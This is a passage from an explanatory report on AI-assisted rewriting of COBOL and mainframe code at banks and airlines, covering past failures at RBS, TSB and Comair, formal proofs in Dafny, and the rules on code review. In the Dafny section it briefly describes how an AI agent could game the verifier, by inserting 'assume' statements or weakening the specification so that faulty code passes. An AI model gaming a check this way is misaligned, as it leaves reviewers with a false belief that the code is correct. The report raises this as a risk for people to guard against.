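People would read 4% of the programs at the lower rate and 60% at the higher rate, and the same seven faulty programs would go live in both cases. These rates come from Verilog code and possibly from different models, so the bank would have to measure its own reviewer on COBOL programs with planted faults.

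### When a model reviews its own work

A model may overlook the kinds of mistakes it makes itself. *Coding Triangle* (2025) found that DeepSeek-V3, an older Chinese model, was more likely to accept its own solutions to programming problems. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites earlier evidence that models favour their own output and give worse answers when they try to correct themselves without outside information.

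In the Bun port, Claude both wrote and reviewed the code. Sumner tried to reduce the bias by giving the reviewing agents a separate conversation, which helped them find serious faults. In one case, the new code asked a library to close a connection later, but Rust freed the connection's memory immediately. The library would then have used the freed memory and freed it a second time. The code compiled and looked plausible, but a reviewing agent noticed the problem.

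The reviewing agents still missed the 19 regressions. A model from another company might have found some of them, but different models often make the same mistakes.

### Proving a fee calculation

Tests check particular inputs, while a formal proof can cover every possible input. The low-resource languages Dafny and SPARK both support such proofs. Dafny, from Microsoft Research, lets a programmer write a specification beside the code and checks whether the code always meets it. SPARK, a restricted version of Ada, has users in aviation and rail.

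This Dafny program should charge $25, or 2,500 cents, after more than five days overdrawn:

```dafny
method OverdraftFee(days: int) returns (fee: int)
  requires days >= 0
  ensures days > 5 ==> fee == 2500
  ensures days <= 5 ==> fee == 0
{
  if days >= 5 {
    fee := 2500;
  } else {
    fee := 0;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line states what the program may assume about its input, and the `ensures` lines state what must be true of its result. The arrow `==>` means "implies". The code between the braces contains a mistake, which Dafny finds like this:

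1. It follows the path where `days >= 5` and records that the fee is 2,500.
2. It compares this path with the rule that the fee must be zero when `days <= 5`.
3. A constraint solver looks for a number of days that follows the path but breaks the rule. Five does both.
4. Dafny reports that it can't prove the rule. By default, it refuses to build the program.
5. The programmer, or an AI model, changes `>=` to `>`. The solver now finds no number of days that breaks either rule, so Dafny accepts the program.

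The earlier tests with 0 and 40 days missed this mistake. A reviewer who trusts Dafny can read the three lines of the specification and skip the code between the braces. An AI model can also use Dafny's error messages to correct its code, much as GPT-5 used compiler messages to learn Idris.

But the specification has to be complete. If someone forgets the last `ensures` line, Dafny will accept a program that charges every customer $25. The reviewer has to notice the missing rule, as with the missing student exemption in the COBOL example. Reading the specification also saves little time here, because it is almost as long as the code. It saves more for a task such as sorting, where a short specification can require the output to contain the same items in the right order, however complicated the code is.

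SPARK can also prove that numbers stay within their allowed range. In the earlier overdraft program, a fee of $110.00 became $10.00 because its field was too small. If a programmer wrote that calculation in SPARK with a maximum fee of $99.99, the prover would report that the result might not fit. Unlike Dafny, the ordinary Ada compiler will build a program that hasn't been proved, so the bank would need its own rule against releasing one.

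A model can also get around the proof. Dafny has an `assume` statement, which makes the verifier accept a claim without proof. An agent trying to remove an error could add an `assume` statement, or weaken the specification until the faulty code satisfies it. Software can search for `assume` statements and report any change to the specification, but a person has to decide whether the change is right. The proof also relies on the specification's assumptions about databases and other outside systems, which may be wrong.

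For a new program, the bank's experts can write down the rules and have a model write code that follows them. For an old COBOL system, someone may first have to extract the rules from the code. If a model extracts them and gets an amount wrong, as Claude Code did with the hospital payment thresholds, the new program can pass Dafny's proof and still use the wrong amount in every case.

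## What happens in banks and airlines when changed code is not checked well enough?

In June 2012, a failed software update at the Royal Bank of Scotland group disrupted banking for at least 6.5 million people in the UK, some for nearly three weeks. Detailed official reports cover that failure, TSB's move to a new computer system in 2018 and the collapse of Comair's crew scheduling in 2004. None of the three involved AI-written code. As of early December 2026, no public report appears to trace a failure at a bank or airline to AI-written code on a mainframe.

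### How a small fault spreads

A bank keeps its customers' balances in a central record called a ledger. The mobile app, cash machines, card terminals and branch staff all rely on it, so a customer with a wrong balance can't get the right one by trying another service.

Batch runs spread a fault further because each job uses the results of the previous one. Suppose an overnight job reads a file of salaries twice and overpays a million customers by £2,000 each, a total of £2 billion. Even if the later jobs work correctly, they calculate interest on the inflated balances, pay bills that the bank should have refused and print incorrect statements.

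The bank can't simply restore the previous evening's ledger, because customers have since withdrawn cash and the bank has sent payments to other banks. Instead, it has to add a correcting entry of −£2,000 to each account. If 1% of the customers have already spent the money, 10,000 of them will go overdrawn, and the bank's programs will charge them fees unless someone intervenes.

Silent errors can take even more work to correct because they last longer. If a bank with 10 million accounts finds a fault in its daily interest calculation after 90 days, it may have to recalculate 900 million daily balances, including some for customers who have since closed their accounts.

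Delays build up too. If the overnight run takes eight hours and the bank has ten hours available for it, the bank can catch up by only two hours a night, so it needs ten nights to clear a 20-hour delay.

Airlines face a similar problem with crews and aircraft. A flight needs a crew that is in the right city and has had enough rest. If the software that tracks crews stops for a day, the airline may have to cancel flights for several more days while it moves crews and aircraft back into place. A fault in air traffic control can affect many airlines at once. A preliminary report attributed more than 2,000 cancelled flights in the UK in September 2026 to a software defect, according to ABC News' *UK air traffic controller blames a millisecond-software glitch for flight cancellations* (2026).

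### RBS and the untested way back

The Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) group also owned NatWest and Ulster Bank, which shared a batch scheduler. This software starts the jobs of a batch run in the right order. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2014), from the UK regulator of financial firms' conduct, gives the sequence of events:

1. **Sunday 17 June 2012:** Technicians replaced version 1 of the scheduler with version 2A, because they could no longer get enough support for the old version.
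2. **Monday 18 June:** The first full run used an unusual amount of the mainframe's capacity, slowed down and failed several times. Staff reran the failed parts by hand and finished the night's work.
3. **Tuesday 19 June:** The technicians went back to version 1. Many jobs then failed to appear in the scheduler's queues.
4. **Wednesday 20 June:** Staff had reloaded most of NatWest's jobs by hand, but Ulster Bank's were still unfinished when the working day began.
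5. **Thursday 21 June:** Ulster Bank was more than a day behind. Jobs from different days were running at the same time and interfering with each other.

The new version, 2A, had problems, but going back to version 1 caused most of the damage. Version 2A was version 2 with a small modification. The technicians had successfully tested going back from version 2 to version 1, but had never tried it from version 2A. Their tests also didn't use realistic amounts and types of data.

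The fault was in the scheduler, but it affected almost every service. These are the numbers of days before some of them worked fully again:

| Service | RBS | NatWest | Ulster Bank (Northern Ireland) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash machines | 8 | 9 | 19 |
| Online banking | 6 | 12 | 20 |
| Card payments in shops | 8 | 9 | 19 |
| Branch counters | No disruption | 9 | 20 |
| International trade and bonds | 29 | 29 | 29 |

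Most cash machines kept running but showed old balances, so some customers couldn't withdraw their money. Shop terminals also checked purchases against wrong balances, and the banks set a temporary £200 limit so that customers could still use their debit cards. RBS had its own scheduler, which protected it from the worst of the failure, but it needed information and payments from the other two banks.

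Payments from RBS group customers also didn't reach people who banked elsewhere. The banks paid about £70.3 million in compensation to UK customers and £460,000 to other people and firms. The Financial Conduct Authority fined the banks £42 million. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the safety of banks, added a £14 million fine, its first, according to its *PRA fines Royal Bank of Scotland, Natwest Bank and Ulster Bank* (2014).

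RBS's auditors had come close to finding the weakness in 2010, when they examined the procedures for undoing scheduler changes. They couldn't test the procedures fully because staff hadn't documented earlier attempts, and they left this out of their final report. The group spent over £1 billion a year on maintaining its computer systems and its mainframes were less than five years old, so money wasn't the problem. By March 2014, it had set up four separate schedulers so that one fault was less likely to reach several banks (RBS, 2014).

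Reading the banks' COBOL line by line wouldn't have prevented this failure, because the fault wasn't in the programs that handled the accounts. A rehearsal with the exact version in use probably would have. The same applies to AI-written code, because if a coding agent makes one more repair after the last rehearsal, the bank has a version it hasn't rehearsed, like version 2A. This case doesn't show how often AI-written programs fail.

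### TSB and the second data centre

TSB had been part of Lloyds Banking Group and still ran on Lloyds' computers when the Spanish bank Sabadell bought it in 2015. Sabadell wanted to move TSB to a new version of its own banking system, which its technology company, SABIS, would build and run. TSB moved most of its services and customer data to the new system over the weekend of 20–22 April 2018.

The data arrived correctly, but many customers couldn't use their accounts. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2022) attributes the technical problems largely to faults in settings, capacity and code. For example, the system's two data centres shared the work so that either could take over if the other failed, but faulty settings in this arrangement cut customers off from the app and website.

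TSB had planned to test the system under heavy use with both centres running. In the weeks before the move, it accepted SABIS's proposal to test only one, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2022). TSB was worried that the full test might disrupt live services, but didn't consider the risk of skipping it. Its technology staff treated this as a purely technical choice and didn't record it or refer it to senior managers.

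The final test report mentioned the omission, but it arrived the afternoon before the board met to consider a 972-page memo about the move. The Financial Conduct Authority thinks the missing test would probably have found the problem, while the Prudential Regulation Authority calls its omission a lost opportunity to find some of the faults.

TSB couldn't return to Lloyds' computers after the move. Customers who couldn't use the app phoned the bank and overloaded its phone lines, so many of them went to branches, where the computers were also failing. The problems affected all 550 branches. TSB didn't get back to normal until 10 December, more than seven months after the move.

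The failure kept up to 1.9 million customers out of online or mobile banking, according to TechRadar, and TSB received 225,492 complaints. The BBC's *TSB suffers £105m loss after computer chaos* reported that about 80,000 customers switched to other banks in 2018, 30,000 more than in 2017. TSB put its costs at £330.2 million, including compensation, extra staff, fraud and lost income, and expected to recover £153 million from SABIS. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million, about a seventh of its cost estimate. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) also required TSB's former chief information officer to pay £81,620 personally.

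A bank that uses AI to rewrite its programs could have the same kind of failure as TSB even if every program is correct. TSB had to deal with two data centres, 85 outside suppliers and millions of people logging in on a Sunday evening, and OpenAI's migration test includes none of these.

TSB also lacked detailed design documents for the new system, so it depended more on tests. A bank that releases AI-written code without reading all of it would similarly depend more on tests, and would have to run them on the same computer setup that customers will use.

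### Comair and the limit nobody knew about

Comair was a regional airline in Cincinnati, owned by Delta. It used a program called TRACK to assign 1,800 pilots and 1,000 flight attendants to flights and to check that they had enough rest. It had installed TRACK in 1986 and leased it from SBS International.

A severe winter storm hit Cincinnati on 22 December 2004. Over three days, Comair entered 6,200 changes to its crews' trips. At about 10 p.m. on 24 December, TRACK reached 32,000 transactions for the month and shut down. TRACK's programmers had written that limit into the code, but neither Comair nor SBS knew about it, according to *Review of December 2004 Holiday Air Travel Disruptions* by Mead (2005), the inspector general of the US Department of Transportation at the time.

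Comair's backup was to schedule crews on paper. This had saved seven flights during a power cut that January, but the airline normally operated more than 1,100 a day. Comair cancelled all its Christmas Day flights. It got TRACK working that evening by restoring the data to its 21 December state and adding only the flights flown since then, which brought the count down to about 25,800.

By then, crews and aircraft were in the wrong places. Comair cancelled or delayed 3,900 of its 4,500 flights from 25 to 28 December. The storm and the shutdown together disrupted about 269,000 passengers' journeys. By 7 January, Delta had given customers refunds for cancelled flights and almost a billion frequent-flyer miles.

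Replaying recorded data from January to November 2004 wouldn't have revealed the limit, because Comair averaged 25,800 transactions a month in that period and never passed 30,000. A test with more transactions than usual would have revealed it. A person reading the code might also have found it by asking what happens when the count reaches its maximum.

The storm may only have made the failure happen sooner. Excluding the changes for cancelled flights, TRACK had counted 25,800 transactions in 24 days. At that average rate, the count would have reached 32,000 around 30 December, although it may not rise evenly through the month.

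TRACK failed because of an old limit, not a recent change. The failure matters for AI-written code because an accurate translation would have copied the limit. A behavioural equivalence test that reached 32,000 transactions would have passed only if the new program shut down too. Models can also introduce new limits, as one did with long file names in the port of Bun.

Removing the limit would have taken weeks of reprogramming and testing, so Comair instead ran one copy of the scheduling module for pilots and another for flight attendants, each with room for 32,000 transactions. It also began checking the transaction total every day. It could have done this since 1986, but no one had known there was a limit.

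### Amazon's disputed outages

The closest public cases involving AI tools come from Amazon, which disputes them. In February 2026, the *Financial Times* linked a December 2025 interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS) to Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool. Amazon blamed a person who had set up access permissions wrongly. It said the interruption affected one cost-tracking tool in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted it about the problem. The newspaper also reported a second incident, a claim Amazon called "entirely false", according to GeekWire.

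The reports of March 2026 concern four serious incidents in one week on Amazon's shopping site. In one, customers could not pay, see prices or use their accounts for six hours. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quotes a briefing note for a meeting about the outages. The note described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Amazon deleted the reference to AI before the meeting, according to *Financial Times* reporting cited in Roytburg's *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (2026).

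Amazon replied that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that only one involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI tool took from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon said the underlying problem was that its systems let one team's mistake spread too far. It also denied introducing new approval rules for engineers who use AI.

The two accounts agree more than they seem to. An "AI-assisted" change could be one that a person wrote after asking a model for advice. Amazon's reply covers incidents from a single week, while the note described a pattern that began in the third quarter of 2025. The accounts do contradict each other on whether senior engineers now have to approve AI-assisted changes.

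Amazon has said it has no compelling evidence that incidents are more common with AI tools. It hasn't published data that would let anyone else check, according to The Register's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages*. Counting the incidents that involved AI isn't enough, because if engineers used AI for half of all changes, about half of the incidents would involve AI even if it added no risk. Four incidents, one of which involved AI, are too few to show whether AI made failures more or less likely.

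The wiki incident is still relevant to banks, whose documentation is often old too. A model that answers from a 1990s manual could give an engineer confident instructions for a system that has since changed. The engineer would then write the faulty change themselves, so a search for AI-written code wouldn't find it.

### The outages of November 2026

In November 2026, a series of failures hit large American organisations. Flights across the US stopped for several hours, many people lost access to Microsoft's email and office software, and United Airlines had a long system failure. Vasile (2026), in *Mullin*, also lists major outages at JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo.

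Much of the blame fell on rushed security updates. AI models had been finding many flaws in software, and organisations hurried to fix them before attackers could use them. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* that bank executives and the National Security Agency told Congress these updates had triggered outages. A congressional official said organisations were applying more fixes at once than their systems could handle.

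Using AI to find a flaw doesn't mean AI wrote the fix, and the reports don't establish who wrote the fixes. In *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*, Betz (2026) reports that the bank's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, blamed "real-time" AI security updates. He could have meant updates made by AI or updates made because of it, and his explanation doesn't show whether the faults were on mainframes.

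Allen (2026), in *Yes, all these tech outages are absolutely related*, offers a different explanation, that companies are breaking their systems by replacing experienced developers with AI-written code. No published investigation appears to have confirmed this for a bank or airline. At least one of the failures seems to have had an unrelated cause. Officials eventually blamed the halt to flights on newly installed fibre-optic cable, according to Hanna and Muldowney, in *Why is Everything Breaking?*

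The banks' explanation is still a warning about checking. Suppose a bank normally releases five changes a week and spends two days testing each one. If AI finds 50 urgent flaws, the fixes need 100 days of testing. The bank can hire more testers, wait while attackers look for the same flaws, or test less. If a model writes the fixes, the queue for testing grows faster.

### Why a bank's AI failure might not become public

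There may be no public case of AI-written code causing a failure on a bank or airline mainframe because few such programs are running there yet. The models that did best in OpenAI's COBOL tests only came out in autumn 2026, and a careful bank would spend months testing their work. The checks may also be catching the faults. But a failure could happen without the public learning its cause, for several reasons.

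Official investigations are slow. The Financial Conduct Authority published its findings on RBS 29 months after the failure and its findings on TSB after 56 months. At that pace, a detailed report on a failure in November 2026 would appear between April 2029 and July 2031.

Companies' first explanations can also be misleading. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2007) found that Comair's press release of 26 December 2004 seemed to blame the weather alone for cancellations caused by its computer failure. The next day, Comair's website acknowledged that the scheduling system had made things worse. A bank's errors can be harder for the public to notice than Comair's 1,100 cancelled flights, because a bank can correct a wrong interest payment without telling anyone except the customers affected.

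The bank may not know that AI caused the fault. If a model writes a COBOL program, one employee edits it and another asks a different model to repair it, the bank will know where each line came from only if it recorded this at the time. Even with good records, it may describe the cause only as "a software update", because a fuller explanation could help attackers or people who want to sue.

The lack of public cases is therefore equally weak evidence that AI-written mainframe code is safe or that banks are hiding failures.

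### The risk of leaving old code alone

Refusing to let AI change an old system doesn't make the system safe. Comair was already replacing TRACK when the old program failed. The airline had chosen a new program in 2003, was testing it by June 2004 and planned to switch in the summer of 2005. CIO's *Bound to Fail* concludes that this was too late. At RBS, technicians changed the scheduler because the old version was losing support, so keeping it would also have been risky.

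The risk tends to grow as experts retire. If a program stops, an engineer who knows it may recognise the problem in minutes, while one who doesn't may need days. A bank that bans AI tools but can't hire people who understand its code may end up with nobody who can repair it.

AI has also made old code riskier to leave alone, because attackers can use models to look for flaws in it. A bank may have only days to change a program that nobody has touched for 20 years. AFP listed both ageing infrastructure and AI-driven fixes as causes of the November outages (*Old infrastructure, AI-driven fixes behind wave of US outages*, eNCA, 2026).

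TSB, by contrast, had a contract that let it stay on Lloyds' stable computers until 2024, so it could have delayed its move by several years and tested more.

Whether a bank should wait depends on how quickly the risk of keeping the old system grows. Suppose 100 banks keep their old systems. One has a serious failure in the first year, two in the second, three in the third and so on, as experts leave. Another 100 banks migrate, and ten of them have a serious failure in the first year, followed by one each year. A third group migrates with better checks, which halve the failures in the first year. The total numbers of failures would be:

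| Years | Keep the old system | Migrate | Migrate with better checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 12 | 7 |
| 5 | 15 | 14 | 9 |
| 10 | 55 | 19 | 14 |

In this example, migration takes five years to become the safer choice, and better checks shorten that to four. But if the old systems kept failing once a year, they would fail only ten times in ten years, and keeping them would be safer than either kind of migration. These numbers are invented, and no bank appears to have published real ones. The example also treats all failures as equally bad, though TSB's problems lasted for months and Comair's program was down for a day.

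A bank can also use AI without letting it change code. A model could list the fixed limits in a program, and an engineer could compare each one with current volumes. At Comair, this might have revealed the limit of 32,000. Models miss things when they describe old programs, so the bank couldn't assume the list was complete. The work would be most useful while the bank still has people who can tell which entries are wrong.

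## What checks do banks, airlines and their regulators require?

Banks generally have to test changes to their software, get someone independent to approve them and have a plan for undoing them. None of the main rules appears to require that a person read every line or that AI-written code be treated differently from other code. Airlines face strict rules for software on board aircraft, but much looser ones for the systems that sell seats and schedule crews.

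### Anthropic, IBM and COBOL

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic announced that companies could use its coding agent, Claude Code, to modernise COBOL systems "in quarters instead of years". Anthropic's *COBOL modernization with AI* (2026) attributes most of the saving to using Claude Code to understand the old code. Claude Code would trace how programs call each other, follow data between them and describe what each program does. The announcement included no test results.

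IBM's shares fell 13.2% that day, their biggest daily drop since October 2000 (Chris Thomas, *IBM posts steepest daily drop since 2000*, Reuters, 2026). Investors had already been selling software shares for months because they feared competition from AI, so the fall is weak evidence of how well Claude Code handles COBOL.

Rob Thomas (2026), who runs IBM's software business, replied for the company the same day in *Lost in Translation*, arguing that translation captures "almost none of the actual complexity". A bank's COBOL programs depend on the mainframe's database, security controls and ways of recovering from failures, all of which the bank has to replace if it leaves the mainframe. The argument is weaker for COBOL that runs on other computers, which Thomas estimates is about 40% of the total.

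IBM and Anthropic both have a commercial interest in this dispute. IBM makes mainframes and also offers an AI coding tool called Bob, which can use Claude (Ashley, 2026, *IBM vs. Anthropic*). The RBS failure supports IBM's argument because it began in the job scheduler, not in the programs that handled accounts. But translated code that rounds interest incorrectly will cost a bank money on any computer.

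In the process Anthropic recommends, Claude drafts tests that compare the new program's output with the old one's, and the bank's staff decide whether those tests are sufficient. The staff also choose which business cases experts should check by hand and how fast the new program has to run. The bank then replaces one component at a time, running the old and new versions side by side. Anthropic doesn't ask anyone to read every line. Its plan relies on the judgment of the bank's COBOL engineers, although the same announcement warns that the people who built these systems have retired.

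Thomas's reply recommends no human checks. In its promotion of Bob for mainframes, however, IBM warns against trusting a model's answer about a large system. Its example is a batch application with 233 programs, 30 of which call a date routine named N991DATE. A leading model searched for direct calls and found only 13 of them. COBOL programs can also make a dynamic call, in which a variable holds the routine's name:

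```cobol
MOVE "N991DATE" TO ROUTINE-NAME
CALL ROUTINE-NAME USING TODAY
```

A search for `CALL "N991DATE"` misses this. When IBM asked about dynamic calls, the model raised its answer to 29 programs, but the correct number was 30. If a bank changed the date routine and retested only those 29, a fault in the 30th could go live. IBM took the correct number from stored information about the application's structure, which is the kind of analysis it sells.

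### Who signs off at banks

Morgan Stanley has said more than most banks about its use of AI on old code. In January 2025, it introduced DevGen.AI, a tool built on OpenAI's models that describes old programs in plain English. Developers then write new programs from the descriptions. The bank's head of technology, Mike Pizzi, said the tool could also translate small sections directly, but didn't always make good use of the new language. *How Morgan Stanley Tackled One of Coding's Toughest Problems* (Bousquette, 2025) gives this as one reason for keeping people involved.

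American Banker's *Morgan Stanley's Tech Chief Used AI to Crack a Major Coding Problem* reports that the bank has since used newer models to automate parts of the translation. A developer who receives finished Java can approve it without thinking about each rule, which they would have to do to write it themselves from an English description.

Morgan Stanley told the trade publication CIO Dive that by mid-2026 it had modernised more than 17 million lines of code in COBOL and other old languages, and saved over a million hours of coding. The bank said it maintained "full human oversight", but did not say who reads the code, how much of it they read or who approves it for release.

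Reading 17 million lines once, at 300 lines an hour, would take about 57,000 hours. That is less than 6% of the time the bank says it saved, or about three and a half hours for each of its 16,000 developers. The bank could therefore spare the time, but most of those developers probably can't read COBOL.

Accounts from other companies also concentrate on speed. The article reposted by HKU SPACE reports that Fiserv, which supplies software to banks, finished a mainframe project in 17 months instead of more than 29. The Brazilian bank Itaú cut the time it spent on testing and on working out what its programs do by more than 90%. These figures come from AWS, whose tool both companies used, and don't show how many faults remained. According to Rob Thomas, Royal Bank of Canada has used an IBM tool to map how its programs depend on each other. Mapping carries less risk because it doesn't change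 any code.

One of the clearest published descriptions of human approval comes from outside banking. Mistral AI, a French developer of AI models, worked on rewriting a 300,000-line Fortran program in C++ for a client whose reservoir engineers study underground oil, gas or water. For each part of the program, AI proposed a structure for the C++ code and an engineer approved it. AI agents then wrote and tested the code, and a person reviewed each set of changes and sent it back until it was acceptable. The engineers knew the subject well enough to judge the design, even if they weren't experts in C++.

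According to CIO Dive, the research firm Gartner predicted in June 2026 that more than 70% of the mainframe migrations started that year would fail because managers overestimated generative AI.

### What airlines have disclosed

No public account appears to describe an airline using AI to rewrite COBOL or mainframe assembler. The closest examples come from Southwest Airlines, which hasn't named the languages involved.

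Southwest uses Amazon's coding tool Kiro to rework old code behind its website. Its engineers remain responsible for "guiding, validating, and owning the outcomes", according to Amazon (2026). In another project, AI extracted requirements from the source code of the system that manages crew leave and attendance, and Southwest's specialists helped review them. PwC, the consultancy that ran the project, reports in *Southwest Airlines* that 90% of the requirements were accepted, but doesn't report how many the AI missed.

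A system like United Airlines' reservation software would be a harder test. United has said that 90% of the software's code and business logic is in assembler, according to View from the Wing's *United Airlines Is Going Dark for 2–3 Hours Next Week* (2026). United is moving parts of the system to the cloud, but the article doesn't mention AI.

### The payment card standard

Firms that store, process or transmit card data must follow the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), known as PCI DSS, which card companies enforce mainly through contracts. It covers a bank's card systems and an airline's ticket payments, but not a savings program that has no connection to card data. Version 4.0.1, which appears to be the current version, replaced version 4.0 at the end of 2024, according to *Your Journey Through Key New PCI DSS v4.x Requirements* (Young,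 2024).

PCI DSS Requirement 6.2.3 makes firms review their custom software for security weaknesses before release. According to the text reproduced by WithPCI, the review can be manual, automated or both, so a firm can comply without anyone reading the code.

If a firm chooses manual review, the reviewer must be someone other than the original author and must know about code review and secure coding, according to WithPCI's page on requirement 6.2.3.1. Management must also approve the change. Under the standard, a person with formal responsibility for releases counts as management if they neither wrote nor reviewed the code, so a manual review involves at least three roles.

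AI makes it less clear who a program's author is. If an engineer asks a model for a program, then reads and approves the result, the bank might argue that someone other than the author has reviewed it, because the model wrote the code. A safer policy is to count the engineer as the author and have someone else review the code, because an engineer who misunderstood what the program should do may put that mistake in the prompt and then miss it in the review.

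The standard also deals mainly with security, so a reviewer could correctly report that an interest calculation has no security weaknesses without noticing that it rounds the wrong way.

### The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks and most other financial firms in the EU since 17 January 2025. It covers savings and loan programs as well as card systems. Article 9 requires firms to record, test, assess, approve, implement and verify every change to their computer systems in a controlled way.

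Commission Delegated Regulation 2024/1774 gives the technical details. Article 16 requires firms to test and approve systems before use and after maintenance, with more testing for more important systems. Firms must also carry out source code reviews that include static testing, which examines the code without running it, and dynamic testing, which runs it. They must deal with any weaknesses and anomalies they find. An anomaly could be a wrong calculation, so this requirement goes further than PCI DSS. However, a firm could probably do much of the work with automated tools.

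Article 17 requires the people who approve a change to be independent of those who request or make it. The firm also needs a way to abandon the change or recover if it fails. Emergency changes can go through a faster procedure, but the firm has to assess and approve them again afterwards. If AI finds dozens of urgent security flaws at once, the faster procedure could become the usual one.

DORA's rules on test data can make tests less effective. Firms normally have to anonymise, pseudonymise or randomise customer data before storing it in a test system, although they can approve exceptions for a limited time. For example, if a bank replaces every account number with random digits, its tests can't reveal the earlier fault in sorting account numbers that contain letters. The bank needs replacement data with the same patterns as the real data.

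### Supervisors in the UK and the US

British regulators concentrate on whether customers can keep using a bank's services. A bank has to identify its important services, such as payments, and decide how much disruption to each would be intolerable. Since 31 March 2025, it has had to be able to stay within those limits during severe but plausible failures. Under these rules, the bank decides how to review code, but regulators can punish it if its controls prove inadequate, as when they fined TSB.

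Formal approval doesn't guarantee a thorough check. In its 2021 review *Implementing Technology Change*, the Financial Conduct Authority examined nearly a million changes that firms had made in 2019. Many firms had a change advisory board, which decides whether major changes can go ahead. These boards approved over 90% of the changes they considered, and some rejected none that year. Good preparation could explain some of the high approval rate, but the regulator questioned how effective the boards were.

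In the US, federal information security guidelines tell banks to consider controls such as separating duties, so that one person can't both make and approve a change. Examiners also have a handbook from the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council, through which banking regulators coordinate. Its August 2024 booklet on developing, buying and maintaining systems covers testing, approval and change management. The booklet is guidance for examiners and doesn't itself impose requirements, but they will probably question a bank that ignores it.

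### Software on board aircraft

Aircraft software gets much closer checking. Manufacturers usually follow DO-178C, a standard that regulators in the US and Europe accept as a way to show that airborne software is safe enough to certify. The amount of evidence depends on what a failure could do:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives needing independence |
|---|---|---|---|
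| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | 0 |

Independence means that someone other than the developer, or sometimes a tool, does the verification. The developer also has to trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. At the stricter levels, the developer has to explain or remove any code that doesn't trace back to a requirement. A bank whose rules are recorded only in its COBOL code would have to write them down before it could trace the code to them.

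Level A software also needs tests in which each condition in a decision changes the outcome by itself. Suppose a bank charges a fee if a customer has been overdrawn for more than five days and the account is not a student account. Two tests can reach both outcomes:

- Six days, ordinary account: fee
- Five days, student account: no fee

If the programmer writes OR instead of AND, both tests still pass. Level A would need tests like these:

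- Six days, ordinary account: fee
- Six days, student account: no fee
- Five days, ordinary account: no fee

With OR, the second and third tests fail because the program charges a fee in both. The American Express tests missed most planted faults of this type, so a bank could benefit from this method even though DO-178C doesn't apply to banks.

DO-178C dates from 2011 and has no special rules for code from language models, but it does limit how far a developer can rely on a tool. If a tool replaces part of the required work and nobody verifies its output, the developer has to qualify the tool, which means producing evidence that it is reliable enough for that use. A developer who used a model to write flight software would have to verify the code in the normal way or qualify the model. Qualifying a model would be very hard if it can give different answers to the same question.

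None of this applies to an airline's reservation or crew systems. Comair's TRACK could ground more than a thousand flights, but its failure didn't endanger any aircraft in the air. US rules limit pilots' working hours and require rest, but let airlines decide how to test the software that tracks both. Since February 2026, EU airlines have also had to manage information security risks that could affect flight safety. A program that loses bookings may not create such a risk, even if it strands many passengers.

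### Does a reviewer have to know COBOL?

PCI DSS, DORA's change rules and DO-178C apply to all code within their scope, including code written by AI. None appears to require a firm to record that a model wrote the code. In September 2025, the PCI Security Standards Council published principles for using AI in payment systems, but these are high-level guidance and add no requirements.

There also appears to be no general rule that a reviewer must know the programming language. PCI DSS comes closest, as its Requirement 6.2.2 requires yearly security training for developers of custom software, relevant to their job and the languages they use. Its conditions for manual reviewers cover secure coding but not knowledge of a particular language. A Java expert could therefore meet the written conditions for reviewing COBOL without knowing that its COMPUTE statement cuts off extra digits.

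Yadav (2026) argues in an American Banker opinion article, *AI-assisted code creates new kinds of risk for payment infrastructure*, that firms can now rewrite payment code faster than they can check its reliability, and that they need new ways to verify it. Until the rules become more specific, banks have to decide for themselves what a competent reviewer should know.

### One change from request to release

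Suppose a bank in Dublin charges 1.5% on card purchases in foreign currencies. It decides to charge 1.75% on purchases made from 1 March 2027, and asks a model to change the COBOL program that calculates the fee. The model writes this:

```cobol
*> Charge 1.75% from 1 March 2027
IF POSTING-DATE >= 20270301
    MOVE 0.0175 TO FEE-RATE
ELSE
    MOVE 0.0150 TO FEE-RATE
END-IF
COMPUTE FOREIGN-FEE ROUNDED = AMOUNT * FEE-RATE
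```

POSTING-DATE is the day the bank enters a purchase on the customer's account, not the day the customer made it. Because 28 February is a Sunday, the bank will post many of that weekend's purchases on Monday 1 March. A customer who spent €200 on the Saturday would pay €3.50 instead of €3.00. If there are 100,000 such purchases, averaging €80 each, the bank will overcharge its customers by €20,000.

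DORA and PCI DSS both apply to this program. A careful bank could handle the change like this:

1. **Request.** The card team writes down the new rate, the reason for it and the date it starts. It includes an example of a purchase made in February and posted in March. Both sets of rules require a description of the change, but neither requires an example.
2. **Authorship.** An engineer gives the request to the model and checks that the change is complete. The bank records the engineer as the author, along with the model's name and the prompt. This record is the bank's own precaution.
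3. **Automated checks.** The program compiles, and static analysis finds nothing wrong. POSTING-DATE is a real field with a valid date, so neither tool has any reason to object.
4. **Tests.** The bank replays January's purchases with the card numbers replaced, and the old and new programs agree. It then tries a purchase made on 1 March and posted on 2 March, and gets the correct new fee. The fault is still there, because none of these purchases crosses the boundary between the two months.
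5. **Review.** A second engineer looks for security weaknesses and finds none, which could satisfy PCI DSS. A third person, who knows COBOL, compares the code with the request and notices the wrong date. The author changes POSTING-DATE to PURCHASE-DATE.
6. **Retesting.** The bank repeats all the tests on the corrected program and adds the card team's example. The €200 purchase now costs the customer €3.00.
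7. **Approval.** A release manager who neither requested nor made the change sees the test results, any tests that staff skipped, and the reviewers' names and knowledge of COBOL. DORA requires the manager's independence, but the bank has to decide what information the manager needs.
8. **Release.** Staff rehearse going back to the old program from the exact version they are about to release. After the first overnight run in March, they check a sample of fees from both months before sending out statements.

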